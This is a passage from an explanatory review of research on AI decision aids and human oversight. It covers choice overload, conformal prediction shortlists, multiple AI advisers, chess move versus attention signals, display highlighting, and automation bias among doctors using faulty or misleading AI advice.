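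The larger display may have attracted people who only wanted to look, which would make it unfair to compare only the shoppers who stopped. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because among all the shoppers who passed, whether or not they stopped, about 12% bought jam after the small display and 2% after the large one.

In another of their experiments, people chose a chocolate from 6 or 30. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more, but also found it harder and more frustrating, and were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked. So even satisfaction can go up or down with more options, depending on whether researchers ask about the process of choosing or the item chosen.

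The effect often did not appear in later experiments. In *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010), Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined the results of 50 published and unpublished experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total. The average effect of a larger assortment was 0.02 standard deviations, or practically zero. But the results varied widely, and more options did harm in some experiments and helped in others. People who already knew what they liked tended to benefit from a larger choice.

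Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman tried to explain this variation in *Choice Overload* (2015), a meta-analysis of 99 results. They found that four conditions made overload more likely:

- The options are hard to compare, or none is clearly the best.
- The task itself is difficult, for example because time is short.
- People are unsure what they want.
- People have to choose something and are not just browsing.

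Once they took these conditions into account, larger assortments did produce significant overload. This is consistent with the earlier average. If long lists harm decisions under half of the conditions tested and help equally under the other half, the average effect is zero even though length matters in every condition. The average therefore depends on which conditions researchers happened to test, so neither meta-analysis gives a figure that a designer can apply to a new list.

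Supervisors meet only some of these conditions. They usually have to choose, often quickly, and their options may be hard to compare. But unlike a shopper with no opinion about 24 jams, a trained controller knows what a good route looks like. It also isn't clear what the equivalent of not buying jam would be in a control room. Supervisors might delay the decision, or tend to accept whatever the aid puts first.

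### When one of the options is right

Members of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, must choose among private plans if they want cover for prescription drugs, and many areas have had dozens of plans. The cheapest plan for a given set of prescriptions can be calculated, so researchers can check whether people find it. In *How Much Choice Is Too Much?* (2009), Yaniv Hanoch, Thomas Rice and colleagues showed people 3, 10 or 20 plans and asked them about the plans' costs. People who saw more plans were less likely to identify the cheapest.

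Part of such a drop occurs because a guess is less likely to be right on a longer list. Someone who guesses at random will pick the cheapest of 3 plans a third of the time and the cheapest of 20 plans 5% of the time. A person who understands both lists equally badly will therefore score worse on the longer one.

A lower score also does not necessarily mean a worse result, because the cheapest of 20 plans is usually cheaper than the cheapest of 3. Suppose that plans cost between $1,000 and $3,000 a year, with every price equally likely, and that people who miss the cheapest plan pick one of the others at random.

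| Plans on the list | Average price of the cheapest | How often people find it (invented) | Average price they pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | 75% | $1,688 |
| 20 | $1,095 | 50% | $1,571 |

People with the longer list make the right choice less often but pay $117 less. Whether the longer list makes their decisions worse depends on whether the researcher measures mistakes or money. Money matters to the person paying for the plan. A supervisor identifying an aircraft or a disease may have only one acceptable answer, in which case counting mistakes is the better measure.

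A single extra option can change a decision. In *Medical Decision Making in Situations That Offer Multiple Alternatives* (1995), Donald Redelmeier and Eldar Shafir described to family doctors a patient with painful arthritis of the hip, whom earlier drugs had not helped and who was about to see a surgeon. Some doctors read that there was one drug left to try, while others read that there were two. All of them could also send the patient to the surgeon without a new drug. Doctors offered two drugs were 19 percentage points less likely to prescribe a new drug than doctors offered one.

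The decision in this study has no right answer, since a reasonable doctor might prescribe or not. But the two groups' decisions are hard to reconcile, because a drug worth trying when it is the only one left is just as worth trying when a similar drug exists. Redelmeier and Shafir suggest that some doctors found it difficult to justify one drug over the other and so prescribed neither. Three options are not many for a doctor to read, so the similarity of the drugs is a better explanation than the length of the list.

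### Shortlists that people may ignore

Conformal prediction produces longer lists when the classifier is less certain. In a preregistered experiment, Cresswell and colleagues tested whether these lists help people more than lists that always have three labels. Both kinds of list were advisory.

Each of the three tasks had 150 participants. Fifty had no list, 50 had a list of three labels, and 50 had a conformal list. In the first task, people identified an everyday object in an oddly angled photograph that appeared for only 0.22 seconds. In the other two, they named the emotion in a Reddit comment or decided what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Participants knew the coverage of their lists and saw the right answer after each choice.

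| Task | Possible labels | Average length of conformal list | Coverage, conformal list | Coverage, three labels | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 20 | 1.68 | 94.1% | 95.0% | 83.3% |
| Emotions | 10 | 2.49 | 91.8% | 94.4% | 67.2% |
| Names | 10 | 1.82 | 98.2% | 98.3% | 91.1% |

People with conformal lists were significantly more accurate than people with three labels in all three tasks, although their lists contained the right answer slightly less often. For emotions, average accuracy was 59.1% with conformal lists and 55.4% with three labels. The speed results were mixed. People with conformal lists were clearly faster than both other groups on names, but on emotions people without a list were fastest, and the differences could have been due to chance. Reading a list takes time, which can cancel out the time it saves.

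The improvement has two possible causes, which the experiment did not separate. Conformal lists were shorter on average, and people could also judge from a list's length how certain the classifier was. A list with one label is the shortest and indicates the most certainty, and people gained most from these lists. When Cresswell and colleagues replaced the photograph classifier with a weaker one that was right 61% of the time, conformal lists lost much of their advantage because fewer of them had a single label.

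A list of one label is a recommendation, so the results support giving people a single recommendation when the classifier is confident and several options when it is not. This does not mean that three options are too many.

These data are weaker evidence against long lists than they may appear. People were less accurate when the conformal list was longer, but so were people who judged the same cases without a list. The classifier produced long lists for cases that people also found hard. A plot of accuracy against list length in a working system will therefore show the same downward slope, even if length has no effect.

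To vary length more directly, the researchers repeated the emotion task with a less efficient method that aimed at the same coverage but produced longer lists. Average length rose from 2.49 to 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. This fits the idea that unnecessary options do harm, but the evidence is weak because the researchers had not planned the comparison and the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. For lists of the same length, people were about equally accurate in both versions. The longer version did worse mainly because it gave fewer lists with a single label.

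On photographs, people with conformal lists were more accurate than both unaided people and the classifier alone, a result called complementarity. On the other two tasks, the classifier alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. For emotions, it was 8 points more accurate than people using the better list.

### A thousand labels and unfamiliar images

Studies with only 10 or 20 possible labels can't test very long lists. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 labels, and some of its lists had more than 90. Each of the 600 participants labelled 16 photographs. A quarter had no aid and had to search for a label. The others saw the classifier's top label, its top ten, or a conformal list, and could also search for other labels.

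Four of the 16 photographs were ordinary. The researchers had spoiled the other 12 with heavy blur, snow or frost to test what happens when a classifier is given images unlike those it was trained on. They also divided the images by how well the classifier did on them (easy or hard) and by the length of their conformal lists (shorter or longer). The table shows people's accuracy, with the coverage of the labels they saw in brackets.

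| Images | One label | Ten labels | Conformal list | Average length of conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter lists | 56% (40%) | 65% (100%) | 74% (90%) | 8 |
| Spoiled, easy | 90% (100%) | 86% (100%) | 80% (100%) | 5 or 28 |
| Spoiled, hard, shorter lists | 17% (0%) | 36% (60%) | 45% (90%) | 30 |
| Spoiled, hard, longer lists | 41% (10%) | 30% (20%) | 51% (90%) | 91 |

On the easy spoiled images, all three displays always contained the right label, and people were most accurate with the fewest labels. On the hard ones, the conformal lists were much longer than ten labels but also much more likely to contain the right one, and people were more accurate with them. Extra labels therefore reduced accuracy when they didn't make the list more likely to contain the right label, but improved it when they made that much more likely.

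Zhang and colleagues observe that accuracy on hard spoiled images did not fall as the lists grew. But the images with the longest lists were also much easier for people to recognise unaided. Without a list, people got 24% of the images with shorter lists right, and a list of about 30 labels raised accuracy by 21 percentage points. On the images with longer lists, unaided people got 52% right, about the same as people who had 91 labels to look through, so the benefit of having a list had disappeared.

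The ten-label list contained the right label for only 20% of those same images, and people who used it scored 22 points below people with no aid. A short list can thus mislead people more than one nine times as long if it omits the right answer. This is automation bias in response to a list instead of a single recommendation.

People also missed right answers that were on their lists. When people mislabelled ordinary images, the right label was on the list 60% of the time for those with conformal lists and 80% of the time for those with ten labels. This is consistent with some people stopping once they found a plausible label, but they may also have read the right label and rejected it.

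Over all 16 images, people were 41% accurate without help, 63% with one label, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal list. These averages depend on the unusual mix of images, three-quarters of which were spoiled. With mostly ordinary, easy photographs, people given a single label might well have been the most accurate. People with ten labels or a conformal list took slightly longer on the task, which lasted about 20 minutes on average.

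The participants did not seem to notice which display helped most. They were willing to pay about $1.78 to use the conformal list again, $1.84 for ten labels and $1.70 for one, differences too small to show a clear preference. Users' preferences are therefore a poor guide to which list makes them accurate.

The displays also differed in whether they showed the classifier's confidence scores, which weakens the comparison. The single label and the ten labels came with scores, but the conformal lists only ranked the labels from most to least likely. People may have done worse with conformal lists on easy images because they lacked the scores, not because they had more to read. There were also only ten images in each combination of difficulty, list length and image type. Coverage stayed at 90% on the hard spoiled images partly because of which images the researchers selected. They found it nearer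 80% with other selections, and the mathematical guarantee does not cover spoiled images.

### Why guaranteed coverage may not help

A list can meet its coverage guarantee and still leave a person unsure what to choose. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Jessica Hullman and colleagues explain this by comparing lists with probabilities. If a doctor knows that a patient has a 70% chance of one disease and a 30% chance of another, and knows how bad each kind of mistake would be, the doctor can use a standard method to work out the best decision. With only a list of the two diseases, the doctor doesn't know how likely each one is.

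They show how many interpretations a list allows with an example of three possible states, which can stand for diseases A, B and C. Before seeing the list, the doctor thinks they have a 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 chance of being right. The aid, which has 95% coverage, then lists only B and C. The doctor might respond in several ways:

- Share the 95% between B and C in their original proportions, which makes B 63% likely, C 32% and A 5%, and treat the patient for B.
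- Treat B and C as equally likely, because the aid listed both, and have no reason to prefer either.
- Choose the treatment with the least bad outcome if it turns out to be wrong, which could mean treating C because it is the more dangerous disease.

The guarantee doesn't show which approach is best. The first, which looks the most careful, treats the average coverage as if it applied to this particular list. When the aid lists exactly B and C, the list might include the right answer 99% of the time or 70%. A doctor could learn the true rate from many earlier lists and their outcomes, but few people have such records.

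The third approach, choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, has some mathematical support. Hullman and colleagues cite a recent proof that it is the best strategy for someone who knows only the list and wants to protect against the worst case. It may suit a doctor ruling out dangerous diseases, but it suits an image labeller less well because all labelling mistakes are equally bad.

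The guarantee may also fail when the person deciding has information that the classifier lacks. If the classifier is given only photographs of rashes, for example, the coverage may be different for patients who have told the doctor they started a new drug last week. Cresswell's and Zhang's participants were given only the image or text that the classifier also had, so their results do not show how much this matters.

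By this argument, raising coverage does not necessarily improve decisions, but it doesn't follow that a list is worse than a probability. Classifiers' confidence scores are often wrong, and correcting them takes a lot of data when there are many labels. People also misuse probabilities. Hullman and colleagues suggest that designers start from what the decision requires and then obtain as much coverage as that allows.

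### More advisers instead of more options

An aid can also add advice without adding options. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had 260 people in Japan make yes-or-no predictions with one, three or five AI advisers. Depending on the task, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

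Each person judged 50 cases. They first gave their own answer, then read each adviser's prediction and reasons in turn, and then gave a second answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 70% of the cases. A language model wrote out the advisers' reasons. People's first answers were right about 64% of the time.

Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% in the income task (p = 0.012), and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% in the dating task (p = 0.002). The number of advisers had no significant effect on predictions about reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

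The result doesn't rule out a benefit from five advisers, because each group had only about 30 people and, for dating, the advantage of five advisers over one came close to significance (p = 0.064). If the advisers had made their mistakes independently, theory would predict a clear improvement, with the majority of three right 78% of the time and the majority of five 84%. But the models had learned from the same data, so they probably made many of the same mistakes, and additional advisers gave people less information than independent ones would have.

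When the five advisers split three to two, people's second answers were no more accurate than their first. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but the advice in those cases may also have been little help. If the advisers are independent, a three-to-two majority is only as reliable as a single adviser, who is right 70% of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out. If the advisers split mainly on hard cases, the majority would be right less often than that. People with five advisers may also have been tired, because they had to read 250 pieces of advice over the session.

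Agreement among the advisers persuaded people whether or not the advisers were right. In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers disagreed with them, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. Unanimous panels still improved accuracy overall in the other two tasks, because they were usually right.

Adding advisers and adding options can therefore fail for different reasons. Another adviser gives people more evidence about the answers they already have, which is useful to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the other advisers. Another option is useful if it might be the right answer. Cutting a list from five options to three can remove the right answer, which cutting the number of advisers cannot do.

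### When length itself does the harm

Longer lists make decisions worse when the added options are wrong, the person has to examine them, and the right answer was already on the list. The clearest evidence is the image-labelling experiment by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, in which shorter lists that contained the right label made people more accurate on all but the easy images. The lists had at most 16 labels and people mostly had to choose from them, so the size of the effect may differ for lists that people can ignore.

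In other cases, a shorter list would not have fixed the problem. In the targeting experiment, a wrong ranking misled people even when the list showed every option. The doctors offered two drugs had trouble because the options were too alike, and they might have found it easier to choose from a longer list in which one drug was clearly better. Zhang's ten-label list did harm on hard images because it usually lacked the right answer, and cutting it to five labels could only have made that problem worse.

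A designer can find out which problem a list has by changing one thing at a time. Adding a few obviously wrong options tests the effect of length, because the original options stay in the same order and the list is no more likely to include the right answer. Shuffling the original options tests the effect of order. If neither change affects accuracy, the designer can then check how often the list includes the right answer.

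## Chess players alerted to a key moment or told the move

An aid can also highlight the moments when a choice matters, rather than narrow the options as the shortlists in those experiments did. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues at INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania compared this kind of help with a recommendation in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025).

About 300 chess players from 55 countries took part. They ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. In some games, a program showed the player the best move at some critical moments, which the researchers call an action signal. In others, it flagged such moments without naming a move, which they call an attention signal. In the remaining games, players had no help.

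Chess programs are much stronger than human players, so the recommended moves were highly accurate. The cockpit experiments measured the harm done by wrong advice, whereas this one could show whether correct advice also has drawbacks.

| | Action signal | Attention signal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the signalled move | Improved most | Improved less |
| Time spent on the signalled move | Shorter | Longer |
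| Quality of later moves without help | Worse | Better |
| Overall, compared with no help | Better | Better |

After an action signal, players also spent longer on their later moves, which used up some of the time they had saved. They still did better than players without help, so their later mistakes did not cancel out the gain from the recommended move.

Alerting expert players to a key moment (an attention signal) gave them over 70% of the benefit of telling them the move (an action signal). Weaker players benefited less from alerts, probably because knowing that a position contains a strong move is of little use to someone who can't find it.

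The researchers' article for managers gives no other effect sizes and leaves unclear whether the 70% refers to the signalled move or the whole game. Either way, the action signal helped experts more.

Poulidis and colleagues say that attention signals work by making players slow down and think. But players also learn from a signal that the position is critical. In an ordinary game nobody tells them this, and they don't have time to study every position as if it were critical. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving some signals at random, because a random signal might prompt more thought but would carry no information about the position.

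### Why a correct move can cost something later

Poulidis and colleagues call the drop in play after a move recommended by the program the "uncharted waters" effect. For example, the best move might give up a knight to start an attack that needs three more precise moves. A player who found this move alone has probably worked out at least some of the attack, but a player who copied it from the program still has to work out the attack after giving up the knight.

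They attribute it largely to reduced effort. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* quotes one participant as saying, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

Less effort could also slow learning. *Research platform overview*, a page on Poulidis's website, describes a training study in which all students received alerts at important positions. After each move, they learned whether they had found the best one. Some could also press a button to see the best move before playing. The title of a paper from this research, *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning*, suggests that the button did harm. Both groups could learn the answer, but students without the button had to try to find it first.

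Effort may not be the whole explanation, because the best move can also lead to a position that is harder to play. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility. A chess engine, a program that evaluates positions, rates each move as if excellent moves will follow, which is the same weakness the agent in the wildfire game has. If the engine recommends only one move and a person plays the rest, the better measure of that move is the average result the person would get from the new position.

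In an invented example, a sharp move wins if the player finds the next four moves, and a quiet move gives a 60% chance of winning. After the sharp move, a player who goes wrong still has a 20% chance. If the player finds each move 70% of the time, the chance of finding all four is 0.7⁴, or 24%. The overall chance of winning with the sharp move is then

0.24 + 0.76 × 0.20 = 0.39

The quiet move is much better for this player, although an engine would rate the sharp one higher. Someone who finds each move 95% of the time would win 85% of the time with the sharp move. The same recommendation can therefore be right for an expert and wrong for a beginner.

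Narayanan and colleagues trained a model on 256 million positions from online games to predict how people would continue, using the players' ratings, which are higher for stronger players, as an input. They then simulated the rest of the game after either the move that the engine Stockfish preferred or the move with the best predicted result for a player of that rating. Choosing the move based on the player's rating won over 2 percentage points more often for players rated 800, near the bottom of the scale, but only about 0.3 points more often for strong players rated 2400.

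These averages are small, and testing them on people could have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers picked positions where their model predicted a gain of at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's move and ordinary human play. Twenty people played 30 games each, starting just after a human move, Stockfish's move or the model's choice. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better after the model's choice than after either alternative (p < 0.001). The gap between the model's choice and Stockfish's move was more than 35 points for the weakest players and disappeared for the strongest.

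The experiment shows that a correct move can be bad advice in selected positions, but not how often this happens in ordinary games. Choosing the positions with the largest predicted gains also tends to favor those where the model overestimated the gain. This may be why the gap disappeared for strong players, but it does not explain why the weakest players gained more than predicted.

Every game in this experiment began after the chosen move, so no player had planned the position they started from. Differences in planning therefore cannot explain why players did worse after Stockfish's moves. Whatever made them do worse may also explain some of the drop after action signals in the other experiment, and that part of the drop would then occur even if players thought just as hard as before.

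An experiment could test the effect of planning by showing every player the move and asking half of them, chosen at random, to work out the next few moves before continuing. This would be fairer than comparing players who were told the move with players who found it after being alerted to a key moment. Both of those groups would continue from the same position, so its difficulty could not explain a difference between them, but those who found the move may be better players.

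Stockfish's assumption that strong play will follow becomes more realistic when the program recommends many moves, because the person makes fewer of the later decisions. In simulated games, the moves chosen for players rated 800 did better than Stockfish's when the program made up to half of the moves. For players rated 2400, this was true only when the program made up to about 5% of them. An adviser who helps throughout a game can therefore recommend more ambitious moves than one who gives a single tip.

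### When highlighting saves time

Highlighting directs attention to a place on a screen, rather than to a moment as a flag in a chess game does. Psychologists studied highlighting in the 1980s, when office workers often had to search long lists of options on computer displays. In *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays*, Fisher, Coury and colleagues (1989) built a mathematical model of this search and tested it in an experiment that varied how many options were highlighted, whether these were in a block or scattered, and how likely the target was to be among them.

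This last probability is the highlighting's validity, which differs from the share of highlighted options that are relevant. If a list has one target and five highlighted options, validity can be 100% even though four of the five are irrelevant.

As a simplified example of how validity affects search time, suppose a person searches a list of 20 options, 5 of them highlighted. The person checks the highlighted options first, then the others, spending half a second on each and stopping at the target.

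| Display | Options checked, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| No highlighting | 10.5 | 5.25 seconds |
| Target highlighted | 3 | 1.5 seconds |
| Target not highlighted | 13 | 6.5 seconds |

When the highlighting misses the target, the person checks 5 options for nothing and then an average of 8 of the other 15. With validity v, the average time in seconds is

1.5v + 6.5(1 − v)

At 90% validity, this is 2 seconds, less than half the time without highlighting. Highlighting breaks even at 25% validity, which is also the share of options highlighted, so highlighting 5 of the 20 options at random would neither help nor harm. This agrees with a 1989 finding by Donald Fisher and Kay Tan that highlighting had no effect on search when it did not predict where the target was.

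Highlighting more options can slow the search. In this example, highlighting saves an average of (20v − h)/2 checks, where v is the validity and h is the number of highlighted options. An extra highlighted option therefore saves time only if it raises validity by more than 5 percentage points. Going from 5 options at 90% validity to 8 at 95% would increase the average time from 2 seconds to 2.5, even though the target would be highlighted more often. Fisher and colleagues used their fuller model to develop procedures for finding the best set of options to highlight.

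The example also assumes that people can pick out the highlighted options instantly. If this takes them half a second, highlighting still saves time on the list of 20 at 90% validity. But on a list of 4 with one highlighted option and 75% validity, it saves only one check, and the extra half second cancels that saving. This may help explain why highlighting slowed people down on displays with few options in earlier work that Tan and Fisher mention in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays*.

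Those experiments used simple displays of letters and numbers. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested highlighting on two Space Shuttle displays, each in its existing format and in a redesigned one. Highlighting affected search time here too, but the effect depended on the format. Valid highlighting helped people search the existing displays, which were poorly laid out. Designers who can improve the layout may therefore have less need for highlighting.

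### Targets without a mark

In the list example, the target is always there and the person keeps looking until they find it, so invalid highlighting only slows them down. A radiologist doesn't know whether a scan contains a tumour and has to decide when to stop looking. If software has marked some suspicious areas, the radiologist may check those and stop too soon.

Suppose that people searching the list of 20 at 90% validity also give up 40% of the time when none of the 5 highlighted options is the target. They miss 40% of the targets that weren't highlighted, which is 4% of all targets. But their average search time falls from 2 seconds to 1.84, because some of the longest searches end early. In a study that measured only time, this would look like an improvement.

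Trafton Drew, Corbin Cunningham and Jeremy Wolfe tested how computer marks affect visual search in *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012). People without medical training looked for targets hidden in visual noise, a rough imitation of a medical image. For some of them, a simulated detection system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distractors, harmless items that resembled targets. People with the marks were better overall at telling targets from distractors, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people who had no marks. The marks could still improve overall accuracy because most targets had them. The cockpit aid also raised overall accuracy, although people missed more of the events it did not flag.

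Eye-tracking showed that people given marks looked at a smaller part of each image, which may explain why they missed unmarked targets. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify items instead of showing them where to look. People did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, but the marks brought no measurable benefit either. They again examined less of the image, so a narrower search does not always lead to more misses.

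Professionals who read mammograms can make the same error. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-Making in Mammography* (2004), Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues found that readers who saw the detection software's marks missed more of the cancers it had failed to mark than readers without the software. The researchers deliberately included many cases on which the software had failed, so the experiment is better evidence of how readers respond to a missing mark than of how much harm the software does in a clinic.

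An attention signal leaves players to find the move themselves, so they are more likely to understand the resulting position. A false signal mainly wastes time, because it gives them no wrong move to copy. But players rely partly on the signal to decide when to think hard. If they have come to expect one at every critical moment, they may take its absence to mean that nothing important is happening and make an omission error, playing an ordinary move where they would otherwise have stopped to think.

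Poulidis and colleagues found that players played better after an attention signal, but the signal had just prompted them to think carefully. The same players might still make more mistakes than unaided players when a signal is missing. An experimenter could measure this risk by omitting the signal at some critical moments and comparing the two groups' mistakes in the same positions.

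## Doctors whose AI adviser is sometimes wrong

The chess program was always far stronger than the players it advised, but an AI system in a hospital can get worse after doctors have learned to trust it, for instance because of a software fault or a change in the patients. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors notice such a decline and can make up for it.

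Forty-eight participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI system. The researchers call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the system was 96% accurate, a figure based on published results for such systems, but had edited the advice so that it was right for 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the third 10 and none of the last 10.

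Half the participants saw the advice before they heard each recording. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the advice and could change it. Their first answers provide a baseline without advice for the same recordings.

Participants' final answers were 81% correct on the first 10 recordings and 58% on the last 10. Unaided accuracy did not change significantly, so harder recordings or tiredness cannot explain the fall. While the AI was 90% accurate, participants did worse than the AI. Once its accuracy was 60% or lower, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it.

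Participants were not told the right answers, but they could have noticed how often they disagreed with the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80% of the recordings right, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI were 96% accurate, they would disagree on about 2 recordings in 10. The table shows how often they would actually have disagreed.

| Recordings | AI's reliability | Expected disagreements |
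|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 2.6 |
| 11–20 | 60% | 4.4 |
| 21–30 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 31–40 | 0% | 8.0 |

Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Of the 24 who judged before seeing the advice, 8 reported a decline when asked, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the advice first, even though answering first should have made every disagreement with the system obvious.

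### Making people think before they see the advice

Asking people for a judgment before showing them the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a decision to make people think about it. Doctors were already using checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose when *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice.

The 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing the advice. The table shows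 how well people identified the ingredient to remove. It combines the last three conditions because their results did not differ significantly.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong advice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced automation bias but did not remove it, and it hardly changed overall accuracy. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the questions with wrong advice. These made up a quarter of all questions, so that gain alone would have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points. Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, which implies that people with forcing did roughly 5 points worse when the advice was right. They had probably become less willing to follow any advice.

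People also rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from forcing than those who enjoy it less when the researchers scored the whole answer, including the replacement ingredient. Both groups improved by similar amounts at spotting the ingredient to remove.

In the heart-sound study, judging a recording before seeing the AI's advice did not help. On the last 10 recordings, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. By then all the advice was wrong, and there were only two possible answers, so every error meant agreeing with the AI. Participants who judged first therefore agreed with it almost half the time, often after giving the right answer themselves.

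The study is weaker evidence that judging first does harm. The difference between the groups changed significantly over the four blocks of recordings (p = 0.037), but the groups hardly differed over all 40 recordings. For the last block alone, a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives p = 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better for those who judged first, so a large benefit in that block is unlikely but a small one is possible.

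Participants who judged first also became less confident in their initial answers, although these were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves instead of the AI. This is a sensible response to a single disagreement. If the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI 96%, the AI will be right in 86% of the cases where they disagree:

(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.96 × 0.20 + 0.04 × 0.80) = 0.86

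It is no longer sensible once disagreements are almost four times as common as they should be. Judging first gives people an answer to compare with the advice, but they still have to decide which to trust. Many participants may have decided based on the stated 96%.

These results contradict the 2021 experiment less directly than they may seem to. Buçinca and colleagues found that people followed wrong advice less often, but did not find that they did better overall. Their participants could also check the AI's explanation and see that it had missed an ingredient, whereas the heart-sound system gave only a verdict. Schlicker's group tested only one kind of forcing, so showing the advice after a delay or only on request might work differently. The new study is still evidence against relying on an initial judgment as a safeguard, especially in a hospital that has told its doctors how accurate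 the system is.

### Better estimates and new mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test may miss a mutation if a sample contains too few tumour cells. The experts first estimated alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with on-screen estimates from a working AI system that made its own mistakes. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

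With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. Everyone worked alone in the first round, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

Some genetic tests require only that at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so the researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on. In 38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI (7%), an expert whose unaided estimate had been on the correct side followed the AI to the wrong side. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right, so the risk from a piece of wrong advice is higher than 7%. In another 29 assessments, correct advice moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

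The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but when experts crossed the 25% threshold to agree with it, they more often abandoned a correct judgment than corrected a wrong one. Both can happen because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing 25%. A laboratory that only needs to know whether a sample passes the threshold could therefore be worse off with an AI that reduces the average error.

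The AI may not have caused all 38 mistakes. Even without advice, an expert who estimates the same image twice will sometimes give one estimate above 25% and one below. A control group that did both rounds without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

There were 19 of these mistakes with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. But this difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, assuming the mistakes are independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

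There is better evidence that time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI. The researchers measured reliance on a scale from 0, for ignoring the AI's estimate, to 1, for adopting it completely. An expert who estimates 40% without the AI, sees its estimate of 20% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's number "anchoring". Moving halfway can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally accurate estimates is usually better than either. The concern is that the experts also moved towards the AI's estimate, though not as far, when it was worse than their own.

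### Patients who should have changed the doctors' minds

Doctors in the heart-sound and pathology studies had to judge the advice without learning the right answers. In practice they may see whether a patient recovers, which could expose a faulty system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 223 physicians.

Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered either way.

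At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Right rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
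| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

By following the labels, the physicians changed the evidence they saw. They gave the effective drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 of the 30 others. At the programmed recovery rates, about 19 patients in the highly sensitive group would recover and 14 in the other. The labels would then seem right, although the groups differed only in how many patients got the drug. If the physicians had treated everyone, about 21 patients would have recovered in each group.

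Treating nearly everyone in a group also leaves few untreated patients to compare with. Only about 3 of the patients labelled highly sensitive went without the working drug, too few to show how such patients do without it. About 13 of the patients labelled less sensitive went without it, and the average rating for this group was almost exactly right.

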